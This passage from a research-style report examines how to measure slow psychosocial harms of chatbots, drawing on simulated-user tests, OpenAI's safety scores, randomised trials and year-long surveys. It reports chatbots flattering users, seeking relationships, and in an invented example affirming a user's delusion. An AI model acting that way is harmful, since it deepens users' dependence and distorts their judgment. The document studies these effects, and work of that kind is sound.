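OpenAI has since added tests in which the simulated user reacts to each reply. Its older tests had become too easy. On the emotional reliance test it introduced in October 2025, OpenAI reported scores of 0.507 for the August version of GPT-5 and 0.976 for the October version. It announced simulations of extended mental health conversations in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). In May, its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gave scores for these simulations, measured as the percentage of the model's replies that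 complied with OpenAI's policies.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 81.8% | 97.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 100% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 100% | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.9% | 96.3% | 91.3% |

The mental health test can hardly show any further improvement, because three models in a row have scored almost 100%. The newest model did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, though OpenAI found the difference was not statistically significant.

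Many conversations can also contain at least one bad reply even when a high percentage of replies are acceptable. Suppose that each conversation had 20 replies and that failures occurred independently. The share of conversations without any failure would be 0.995²⁰, or about 90%, for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.963²⁰, or about 47%, for GPT-5.5 Instant. If all the failures came from a few conversations in which every reply failed, the share for GPT-5.5 Instant could be as high as 96%. OpenAI didn't publish the number of replies or how the failures were distributed, so readers can't tell which figure is closer to the truth. Without that information, these scores also can't be compared with the 60% that Anthropic reported for simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, which counted whole conversations.

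OpenAI's September 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra included conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI reported clear gains over its earlier models but cautioned against comparing scores from different system cards, because it changes its policies, tests and judges over time. An evaluator who wants to track progress across models should ask the developer to run the same test on the old and new ones.

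### Judging the whole conversation

Many tests of conversations score only the last reply. Morrin argues that they should assess the whole dialogue, because a risk can emerge early and build up even if the ending looks acceptable. He compares testing only the final message to an alcohol programme that helps only people who already have jaundice. He also points out that medical school examiners watch a trainee doctor's entire interview with an actor.

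An invented example shows what a final score can miss. Three models each talk for ten turns to a simulated version of the man with the receipts, and a judge scores every reply from 1 (safe) to 10 (clearly harmful).

| Model | Scores for turns 1 to 10 | Last reply | Average | First score of 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2.0 | never |
| Early peak | 2, 5, 7, 8, 8, 7, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 2 | 5.1 | turn 3 |
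| Late climb | 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 8 | 5.1 | turn 7 |

A test of the last reply would rate Steady and Early peak as equally safe, because both end by suggesting that he get some sleep and talk to his brother. But by then Early peak has spent four turns telling him that the numbers are probably a message, and he may not believe the correction. If he had closed the app after the fifth turn, he would never have seen the correction.

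Early peak and Late climb have exactly the same average, but they need different repairs, which the average alone can't show. The developer of Early peak has to find out why it accepts a strange idea so quickly. Late climb resists at first and gives way under pressure, so its developer should work on long conversations. Extending the test to 20 turns might reveal even worse replies.

Real models differ in this way too. On the ChatGPT website, Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to outside help about equally often overall, but at different points in the conversation. GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn.

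Scoring every turn is practical because the judge can reread the conversation at each step. Deciding what counts as a bad path is harder. Morrin suggests recording when the first warning sign appears, how the user's certainty changes, and whether the chatbot keeps offering help. He still wants tests of single replies for acute dangers. These tests are needed because a model that explains a method of suicide has failed, whatever it says later. He also questions the usual remedy of ending the conversation as soon as suicide comes up. Evidence from psychotherapy and crisis lines suggests that abrupt endings can do harm, which a test would miss if it counted every refusal as a success.

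### What a simulated user leaves out

Ten or even 40 turns are few compared with the hundreds of exchanges in reported cases, one of which involved more than 3,000 messages. A peer reviewer raised this about SIM-VAIL, and the researchers agreed to describe it as a short-horizon audit. To check whether stopping early had distorted their results, they also extended the shorter conversations to ten turns, and the average score rose by only 0.23 points. This is reassuring about the first ten turns, but the check did not cover conversations hundreds of turns long.

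With enough money, a tester could run a 500-turn conversation, but it would still differ from six weeks of use because real users leave and come back, and the chatbot may remember what they told it. SIM-VAIL, VERA-MH, and Kirgis and colleagues' tests on the website all left out memory from earlier conversations, so they could not have caught the chatbot that stored "your signals" as a fact and brought it up again weeks later. Testers could imitate repeated use by running a series of conversations and carrying the stored notes from one to the next.

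They would still have to decide how the user changes between conversations. A model playing the man with the receipts can write that it slept for three hours, but only because its instructions or training made that a plausible thing to write. Because the simulation involves no real user, the test cannot show whether the chatbot's replies would make a person sleep less or withdraw from friends.

Testers' assumptions also determine when a simulated user gives up. Belli and colleagues found that their first simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The researchers then told the models playing the users to leave when they no longer expected useful answers, and many left in apparent frustration. SIM-VAIL's simulated users had the opposite instruction and kept pressing. Some real users give up after two bad answers and others stay all night,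 but slow harms occur mostly among those who stay.

For the same reason, the SIM-VAIL researchers were cautious about interpreting an experiment in which they replaced a harmful reply with a safer one. The simulated users pushed slightly less hard afterwards, but the researchers told their reviewers that firm conclusions would require more realistic simulated users and a tested way to score them.

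Even a real person's transcript doesn't reliably show their state of mind. Morrin notes that the psychiatric patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. A judge that reads only text would probably rate a quiet user as fine even if that user was getting worse.

### Checking simulations against real users

A simulation would be a good proxy for slow harm if its scores predicted what later happens to real people. Agreement between judges and clinicians is not enough to show this, because clinicians reading a transcript could all be wrong about its effect. Even if the simulated conversations are realistic, the model that does worse in the test may not do more harm in use.

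In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) came closest to such a check. They ran four published safety tests on Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support, and then examined 20,000 real conversations with it. On the tests related to suicide and self-harm, Ash failed 0.4% to 11% of the time. In the real conversations, clinicians confirmed only three cases in which someone mentioned self-injury and received no crisis resources.

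The comparison supports the view that difficult tests greatly overstate how often a chatbot fails in ordinary use, but the two sets of figures don't measure quite the same thing. Most real conversations don't involve suicide, and the real product had an extra layer of safeguards that the tests left out. Four of the six authors work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI. The study looked at replies, not at what happened to users, so it doesn't show whether a model with worse test scores does more harm.

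GPT-5.5 Instant scored slightly worse on emotional reliance in simulations, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users. The company said it would investigate the difference. The simulation may have picked up a weakness that rarely matters, the live trial may have been too small or too short to reveal it, or the worse score may have been due to chance.

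None of these studies compared simulation scores with users' later health or wellbeing. Researchers could run the same judge on conversations from people who have agreed to take part, then check whether those with worse scores sleep less or become more dependent over the following weeks. Morrin proposes something similar, linking donated transcripts to health records. Such a comparison would test the judge but not the simulated users.

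Testing the entire simulation requires several versions of a chatbot. Researchers would rank the versions by their simulation scores, assign real users to them at random, and compare the ranking with how those users were doing some weeks later. With only two versions, a simulation with no predictive value would still get the order right half the time by chance. With four, that chance falls to one in 24, but the researchers would need four groups of users, each large enough to reveal a difference in wellbeing.

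## Running controlled studies that last several weeks

A simulated user cannot become lonelier, so researchers have to study real people to learn whether a chatbot makes its users lonely. The most direct method is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers assign participants to conditions by chance. If the groups are large, each will have about the same share of shy people, poor sleepers and heavy chatbot users, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the conditions.

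Several teams have run trials of this kind for three to six weeks. Developers rarely have that long before launching a model, so they would usually have to test an earlier snapshot or make the trial one stage of the release.

### Designing a trial

Researchers have to decide what to randomise. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned each of 981 people a way of using ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The combinations made nine groups of about 109 people. Roughly a third of the participants used each mode, spread across all three conversation types, so one trial could test the effects of both mode and conversation type. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*,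 Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot encouraged friendship with its user. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied how readily a chatbot agreed with its user. A developer deciding on a release would randomly assign participants to the old or new version of the model.

What a trial can show depends on its comparison group. Everyone in Fang and colleagues' trial used a chatbot, so it could show that one mode was worse than another but not that chatbots made people lonelier. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had people spend ten minutes a day on either the companion chatbot Replika or word games. Both groups gave up the same amount of time, so any difference between them would come from the chatbot itself. Ibrahim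 and colleagues included a group that only answered surveys.

Studies this long need some comparison because people change even without a chatbot. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial of an AI wellbeing app, loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, though faster among the app's users. Without a control group, the researchers might have credited the app with the whole fall. The trial also suggests that slow effects can be good. By week six, the app's users reported more positive feelings than the control group, by about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary).

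The daily dose in these trials is small. Five minutes a day for 28 days comes to two hours and 20 minutes, which the woman in the new city might spend typing in a single evening. Researchers would struggle to justify assigning anyone to chat until three in the morning, so trials mostly measure light use. Trials also usually pay participants to turn up, so their attendance is poor evidence of a craving.

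Finally, the researchers choose what to measure and when. Kirk and colleagues asked participants how engaging the chatbot was after every conversation and how attached they felt once a week, but measured depression, anxiety and loneliness only at the start and end. Frequent measurement can show whether an effect was growing or fading when the trial stopped. The researchers must also track who drops out, because a chatbot that drove away its most distressed users would look safer than it is if the trial measured only those who stayed. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 1,820 of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between the conditions.

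| Trial | People | Length and dose | Assigned by chance | Group without a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 28 days, at least 5 minutes a day | mode and type of conversation | none |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks, 5 to 10 minutes each weekday | strength of relationship-seeking, topic, memory | none |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 21 days, at least 10 minutes a day | chatbot or word games | word games |
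| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks, 4 conversations a week | sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none | surveys only |

### Heavier use and worse outcomes

Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use of the chatbot. They found no significant effect of the assigned mode or type of conversation on any of the four, although the conversations differed. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

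That last result does not establish that heavy use made people lonelier, because the researchers did not randomise how much people used the chatbot beyond the daily minimum. Heavy use may have had that effect on some people, but a participant whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier first and then turned to the chatbot. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the trial would not remove this problem, because the break-up came later. Researchers could test whether heavy use increases loneliness by randomly assigning different daily limits.

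Heavy use can be a useful warning sign even if it does not cause harm. A developer deciding which users to survey first could reasonably start with those who type the most.

Participants in the trial who began with high scores for loneliness or dependence tended to finish with lower ones. This is called regression to the mean. Some people score high partly because they took the survey during a bad week, and they score closer to normal the next time. If a study recruited only highly dependent users and gave them all a new model, their scores would probably improve even if the model made no difference.

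### When adjusting for time spent misleads

The published conclusions of this trial have changed. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that the assigned conditions had effects. At average daily use, it linked personal conversations to more loneliness but less dependence, and text to worse outcomes than voice after adjusting for time spent with the chatbot. The later abstract, on the MIT Media Lab's website, reports no significant effects of the conditions. Anyone who cites the trial as evidence that texting a chatbot makes people more dependent than talking to it is relying on a superseded result.

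Fang and colleagues do not explain the change in the abstract, but the adjustment for time spent with the chatbot was a weak point. Adjusting for something people report before assignment, such as initial loneliness, is safe and usually makes a trial more precise. But time spent with the chatbot is measured after assignment and depends partly on the assigned group, so people who spent equal time in different groups may be different kinds of people.

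In an invented example, half the people in each group are prone to dependence and will score 3 at the end of the month whatever they use. The other half will score 1. Voice is more fun, so everyone assigned to it chats five minutes longer.

| Group | Half of the group | Minutes a day | Final dependence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | prone | 10 | 3 |
| Text | not prone | 5 | 1 |
| Voice | prone | 15 | 3 |
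| Voice | not prone | 10 | 1 |

Both groups have an average score of 2, which correctly suggests that the mode makes no difference. But among people who chatted for ten minutes, those using text score 3 and those using voice score 1, because all of the texters are prone and none of the talkers are. A regression that adjusts for time makes the same comparison, so it wrongly estimates that text adds two points of dependence.

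In the real trial, too, participants spent longer with the voice versions, and text looked worse after the adjustment. The error would produce this pattern, although other explanations are possible. Reviewers of a developer's trial should first ask for the unadjusted comparison between the assigned groups, then check that the developer measured all the adjustment variables before assignment.

### A change in whom people would confide in

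The assigned conditions did affect a different outcome in the same trial. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants before and after the 28 days whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues, and whether they would choose a human. Participants could choose both.

| Assigned conversations | Would choose AI: before, after | Would choose a human: before, after |
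|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, 43.2% | 82.6%, 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9%, 34.4% | 80.5%, 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2%, 19.0% | 83.1%, 81.6% |

Willingness to confide in an AI rose significantly more in the personal and open-ended groups than in the non-personal group. Willingness to confide in a human fell in the personal group by significantly more than in the non-personal group, but the open-ended group showed no such difference. This analysis adjusted for people's initial preference for AI and their assigned mode, so it avoids the problem with time spent.

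In the first column of figures, the personal group was already much keener on AI than the non-personal group before the trial. With about 330 people in each group, chance would rarely produce so large a gap. The imbalance probably does not explain the result, because a group that starts high by luck usually drifts back down, and this one rose further. It would still be worth knowing how the gap arose.

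A preference for confiding in AI is not harmful in itself. Some people may have found that ChatGPT helped them think through a problem. Shi and colleagues also found that people were more likely to prefer AI afterwards if the chatbot had often validated their feelings, but they did not randomise validation, and someone who shares more problems will receive more of it.

### A chatbot at five strengths

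Kirk and colleagues wanted to vary a chatbot's warmth in small, controlled steps. They used Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download, and a technique called a steering vector. As a model processes text, it turns it into lists of numbers called activations, which pass through many layers. The researchers trained another list of numbers, v, on thousands of examples that each paired a reply seeking a relationship with one avoiding it. During the trial, they added a multiple of v to the activations A at one layer:

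A′ = A + λv

At λ = 0, Llama behaved as usual. At λ = 1, it was warm, made jokes, and claimed to have feelings and experiences of its own. At λ = −1, it was cold and formal. The trial also used 0.5 and −0.5. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 behaved like Llama at about λ = 0.28.

Participants could not easily change the steered model's manner by asking. When the researchers simulated users who asked it to behave more like a close friend or a tool, its manner shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Models given their personality through written instructions shifted by about four points. This matters in a trial of several weeks because participants who can change their chatbot's manner can undo their assignment.

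In separate tests, increasing λ also made the model much more sycophantic. A developer therefore cannot tell from the trial whether to worry about the model's warmth or its sycophancy.

The participants were UK adults chosen to match the census on age, sex and ethnicity. Each had a conversation every weekday for four weeks, either about personal and emotional matters or about UK policy. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions (λ above zero) 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below zero). By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points, because people had gradually tired of the relationship-seeking versions and come to like the relationship-avoiding ones more. They rated the two about equally helpful throughout.

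Attachment moved in the opposite direction. Each Friday, participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Over the month, those with relationship-seeking versions scored about 6 points higher. Scores rose by almost 2 points a week across all conditions, and slightly faster with warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Some may also have been sorry that a paid study was ending, but that applied equally to every condition, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

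Engagement and attachment peaked at λ = 0.5 rather than at the warmest setting, and very warm versions put some people off. A trial that compared only the coldest and warmest versions could therefore have underestimated the effect of a moderately warm chatbot, which is closer to what companies sell.

### Wanting it more while liking it less

Psychologists distinguish between liking an experience and wanting to repeat it. The two usually go together, but in addiction the wanting can grow as the liking declines. Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern by fitting two trend lines for each person, one for how likeable and engaging they found the chatbot and one for how sad they felt at the end of the week.

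Liking fell while wanting rose for 23.0% of participants. Both rose for 45.2% and both fell for 18.1%. The remaining 13.8% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more.

The 23% does not measure how common dependence was, because the main classification used only whether each line rose or fell. Someone whose sadness rose from 10 to 12 while their enjoyment fell from 80 to 79 would count. If each line were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the other, a quarter of people would be in this category. The actual directions were not random, since liking and wanting often moved together, but the comparison shows how little a person had to change to qualify.

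The difference between randomised groups is more informative. The researchers estimated that one additional person would show the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, a difference of about 4 percentage points. The evidence is borderline, because a gap at least this large in the expected direction would occur about 2.5% of the time even if there were no real effect. There was stronger evidence of a larger difference between people who discussed emotional matters with a relationship-seeking version and people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one, estimated at one additional case per 11 people.

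After a month of conversations, the chatbot's relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on psychosocial health. The researchers combined standard questionnaires into scores for emotional health (mainly depression, anxiety and wellbeing) and social health (loneliness and social connections). The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. For social health it was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. These narrow intervals make a large average effect very unlikely at this dose. They are weaker evidence against harm to a small group of vulnerable people, because an average across hundreds of others could hide their decline.

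Discussing emotional matters left people with slightly worse emotional health than discussing politics did, by 0.06 standard deviations.

### What a single session would have missed

If a developer had compared the warm and cold versions in one session, users would have found the warm one much more engaging and neither one more helpful. The developer would have had little reason to choose the cold one.

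A second study by Kirk and colleagues shows how little evidence of harm a single session would have revealed. They gave 1,506 other people one session with a randomly chosen version and surveyed them about a month later. The version had no detectable effect on whether people intended to seek AI companionship in future. But after four weeks of use, those intentions were about 6 points higher with relationship-seeking versions. By then, these versions had lost most of their advantage in engagement, and their users were sadder at parting and in no better health.

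So a one-session test would have favoured the wrong model for anyone trying to avoid emotional dependence. A developer who cared only about engagement would still have picked a warm version at week four, because the warm versions remained slightly ahead. If both trends had stayed linear, the cold versions would have caught up after roughly 11 more sessions, but the trial ended before then.

At the end of both studies, participants heard that the servers would shut down, and they could either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. In the month-long study, 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single session. Saying goodbye took a little time, so the choice is useful evidence beyond a questionnaire. But comparisons between the two studies are weaker than those within each one, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session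 or a month of sessions. The people who signed up for a month may have differed from those who signed up for a single session.

The same caution applies to the suggestion that emotional conversations are more a missed opportunity than a direct harm. People who discussed politics for a month had better emotional health than people in the single-session study, while those who discussed emotions had about the same. Taken at face value, this would mean that talking about politics helped and talking about feelings did nothing. That is surprising, and because people were not randomly assigned to one study or the other, differences between the participants could explain it.

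### Three weeks of flattery

Cheng and colleagues showed in single-session experiments that flattering replies can make people less willing to apologise. Some of the same researchers worked with Ibrahim on a longer trial, in which participants had 12 conversations over three weeks with a version of GPT-4o that either agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

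Models tend to agree with users by default, so making a neutral chatbot took two steps. GPT-4o wrote a reply without instructions to take a side, and a second call to a model then removed any validating language. A developer who uses an ordinary model as the "neutral" condition may therefore be comparing a more flattering chatbot with a less flattering one.

Ibrahim and colleagues named four main outcomes before they began and found an effect on one. Participants generally preferred to take personal problems to close friends and family rather than to the AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The study found no significant effect on how well participants felt others understood them, on their intellectual humility or on whether they rated themselves above average.

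People who used the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their social lives, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the sycophantic chatbot's user would be less satisfied about 56% of the time. The researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so the result should be replicated before anyone relies on it. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people.

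One possible explanation is that friends seem less understanding when a chatbot always understands. One result supports this: the effect on satisfaction was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the gap between how well people felt understood by the AI and by other people. But they measured that gap after assignment, so something else that changed during the three weeks could have affected both the gap and people's satisfaction. The adjustment for time in Fang and colleagues' trial has the same problem.

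The group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, so the researchers had no comparison for anything they tracked week by week. A developer planning a similar trial could send the control group every survey at little extra cost.

This trial shows the risk of choosing models by preference more clearly than it shows lasting harm. In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say its advice was the most useful. Developers relying on a short preference test would have chosen the sycophantic chatbot, even though its users in the trial were less satisfied with their social lives three weeks later.

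### A companion chatbot against word games

Guingrich and Graziano's trial came closest to testing whether having a companion chatbot at all is bad for people. After 21 days, they found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships compared with playing word games.

But with only 183 people, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. If the groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, roughly twice the difference in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found. The result is therefore evidence against a large average effect in three weeks, but it provides little evidence about whether there was a small one.

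The researchers also found that people who wanted more social connection tended to see Replika as more human, and that people who saw it as more human reported a greater impact on their relationships. The impact score ignored direction, so someone who said the chatbot had greatly helped their relationships received the same score as someone who said it had greatly harmed them. The finding identifies users who might be worth following more closely, but because the researchers did not randomise how human the chatbot seemed, it doesn't show what would happen if a developer made the chatbot less humanlike.

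*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) found that four weeks after the trial, word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot Replika. This suggests that continued use alone does not prove addiction. Had the researchers followed only the chatbot group, everyone who kept using Replika might have looked like a worrying case. The result does not show that the chatbot is safe, since a word-game habit can be harmless and people may rarely act on a harmful attachment.

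### Do the questionnaires measure dependence?

Some psychologists think researchers have been too quick to describe people as attached or addicted to chatbots. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review by the clinical psychologist Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their co-authors, who concluded that the 12 studies they examined did not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

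The disagreement is partly about definitions. In classic attachment theory, a person wants to stay close to an attachment figure, turns to them for comfort, uses them as a secure base for exploring the world, and feels distress when separated. Enjoying a chatbot's company does not establish attachment in this sense. Addiction involves losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite harm. Someone who asks a chatbot for reassurance every day might do none of these things. Impram told Dolan that his team wanted to look at what researchers had measured before drawing conclusions from their labels.

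The review also argues against grouping very different technologies together. A physically present robot, a scripted chatbot and a modern language model may produce different kinds of bond, so evidence about one should not automatically count as evidence about the others.

The records of the review's original literature search did not survive, so the team reconstructed the selection of studies and does not claim that it is complete. The review covers work up to 2025, so it leaves out the newest trials. More importantly, studies that did not measure loss of control could not have found it. The review therefore gives good reason to doubt the label "addiction", but much weaker reason to think that addiction to chatbots does not occur.

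In their trial, Kirk and colleagues asked about sadness at parting, which fits one part of attachment, and about wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, which comes close to another, seeking comfort. The outcomes they reported did not include failed attempts to cut down, and relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on social health. By the strict definition, the trial found some ingredients of attachment but did not establish an addiction.

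Other researchers argue that the addiction framework is still useful. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that may interact with a vulnerability to psychosis. Their viewpoint article draws on early clinical observations, so it offers a hypothesis to test rather than a direct rebuttal of the 12-study review. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, describes studies in which users spent more and more time with AI or felt incomplete without it. A University of British Columbia press release, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), reports research finding that some people's use has become addictive and affects their daily lives. If that research holds up, it addresses the stricter criteria more directly than a question about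 sadness does.

A developer choosing between two models does not have to settle this argument over definitions first. If users were randomly assigned to the models, and one group is more distressed at parting from its model but no better off, the developer has reason to investigate that model whether or not anyone qualifies for a diagnosis. Strict definitions matter for estimating how many users have been harmed, which can't be worked out from a 6-point gap on one question about sadness.

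Better questionnaires would help with both tasks. They could ask whether people had tried to cut down and failed, how they slept, and what they had stopped doing to make time for the chatbot. Researchers could check some of the answers against usage logs, and can test distress at separation more directly with experiments that ask people to stop using the chatbot. The woman in the new city might answer a single question about missing the chatbot the same way as someone who had merely enjoyed a routine. A question about the invitations she had turned down would be more likely to tell them apart.

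## Following users for months and testing what happens when they stop

The longest of the controlled trials lasted six weeks, and the woman in the new city ended up in tears in week nine. To study longer periods, researchers usually survey people who already use a chatbot, then survey them again months later. They can then tell whether a habit persists or escalates, and whether time with the chatbot displaces time with other people.

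Long studies are hard to run. Few people would use an AI companion for a year, or give one up, because a researcher assigned them to, so these studies rarely have random assignment. Participants drop out, and the company may replace the model halfway through. Researchers can track a small group more closely. Guingrich and Graziano describe an earlier study that followed new Replika users for 12 weeks and interviewed them every four weeks, but it had only 28 participants.

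### A year on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. Both times they measured how large a part the chatbots played in users' daily lives (intensity), whether users turned to them for companionship, and how readily users confided in them. They measured wellbeing with six questions on matters such as loneliness and life satisfaction.

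Habits persisted over the year. Other things being equal, someone whose use was one standard deviation more intense than average at the start tended to be 0.43 standard deviations above average a year later. The equivalent figure for confiding was 0.14. People who first gave companionship as their main purpose scored about 0.49 standard deviations higher on companionship use a year later than people who gave another purpose. Intense early use also predicted more companionship use (0.32) and more confiding (0.28) later, whatever the person's original purpose.

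There is less evidence of escalation. A coefficient of 0.43 means that people tended to keep their rank, but everyone's use could still have fallen. Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using the chatbots. Among the other 331, the number who called their chatbots some kind of companion rose from 173 to 217, but this count leaves out everyone who quit.

Zhang and colleagues split the association between early use and later wellbeing into an indirect part, which runs through continued use, and a direct part, which is the rest. For intensity of use, early use predicted later use with a coefficient of 0.42, and later use was associated with slightly lower wellbeing (−0.08) among people who had started out alike. Multiplying the two gives an indirect association of about −0.03 standard deviations.

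| Measure of use | Early use to later use | Indirect link to wellbeing | Direct link to wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0.42 | −0.03 | −0.03, not significant |
| Companionship, from people's own descriptions | 0.28 | −0.02 | −0.03, not significant |
| Companionship, as a stated purpose | 0.23 | −0.01, not significant | −0.03, not significant |
| Confiding | 0.29 | −0.02 | −0.04, not significant |

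The direct estimates are about as large as the indirect ones but less precise. For intensity, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 0.06, so a modest direct link is possible, but the study did not find one. Wellbeing at the start predicted wellbeing a year later (coefficient 0.75) far better than any measure of chatbot use did.

### Who was missing a year later

Only 37% of the original participants completed the second survey, mainly because about 60% had left Prolific, the website through which the researchers recruited them. Of the roughly 480 people the researchers could still contact, over 90% came back. Leaving Prolific probably has little to do with Character.AI, so this loss is less worrying than 700 refusals would be. It is still far greater than in short studies. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, kept 76% of their participants through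 four weekly sessions.

Intense users were also less likely to return for the second survey, and people with low wellbeing were more likely to, so a simple before-and-after comparison is misleading. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the first average covers all 1,182 people, while the second covers only those who returned, a group that was less happy to begin with. Zhang and colleagues corrected their models for differences of this kind, but they acknowledge that no correction can remove bias from things they did not observe.

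Missing people matter even more when the harm is rare. Suppose that 22 of the 439 who returned, or 5%, had become seriously dependent. The true share of the original group would be 2% if none of the 743 missing people had, and 65% if they all had. Neither extreme is believable, but a plausible rate of 15% among the missing would bring the overall share to 11%. A developer who reports prevalence from a long follow-up should show how the figure changes under several such assumptions.

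### Less time with other people

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether chatbot use displaces time with other people. In the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (0.14). When the researchers took this contact into account, the link between intensity of use and lower wellbeing shrank from −0.08 to −0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that reduced contact mainly explains the link, but about three quarters of it remained, which suggests a smaller role.

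A bigger problem is that the researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, alongside wellbeing and current chatbot use. A user who loses his job in month 11 might feel worse, see fewer people because he no longer goes to an office, and chat more because his days are empty. The model would show displacement even though the chatbot had not caused any. Without an earlier measurement, no one can tell whether the intense users had always seen fewer people.

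In one check, the researchers replaced later chatbot use with blends of early and later use. The link with wellbeing stayed negative, and they take this as a sign that the result is robust. But the link weakened as the blend gave more weight to early use. This could mean that low wellbeing was driving current use, or that chatbot use does lower wellbeing but the effect fades when people cut down.

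### Lonely first or chatting first

Chatbots may make people lonely, or lonely people may seek out chatbots. Researchers testing the first possibility call the second reverse causation. A single survey can't distinguish between the two.

| | Month 0 | Month 4 | Month 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's loneliness | low | high | high |
| Ana's chatbot use | low | low | high |
| Ben's loneliness | low | low | high |
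| Ben's chatbot use | low | high | high |

In month 8, Ana and Ben look identical. The earlier surveys reveal that Ana became lonely and then turned to the chatbot, while Ben turned to the chatbot and then became lonely. With many people, a simple analysis fits two equations, where L is loneliness, C is chatbot use, and the numbers mark consecutive surveys:

L₂ = aL₁ + bC₁

C₂ = cC₁ + dL₁

If b is positive, among people who are equally lonely now, those who chat more tend to be lonelier at the next survey. If d is positive, among people who chat equally often now, the lonelier ones tend to chat more later. Both b and d can be positive at the same time.

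Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, looked for both patterns in adults from four Western countries over 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, the researchers ran four surveys, each asking about the previous four months, and 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all of them. In each survey, 26% to 30% reported using chatbots socially, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions. Average social use did not change significantly over the year, so there was no general escalation here either.

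People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and increased use predicted greater isolation. But Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict less connection.

Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that a technology is more likely to change a passing feeling than someone's stable view of their social life. That is plausible, but the result for isolation may also have arisen by chance. The analyses were exploratory, so Folk and Dunn urge caution. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots then make them lonelier.

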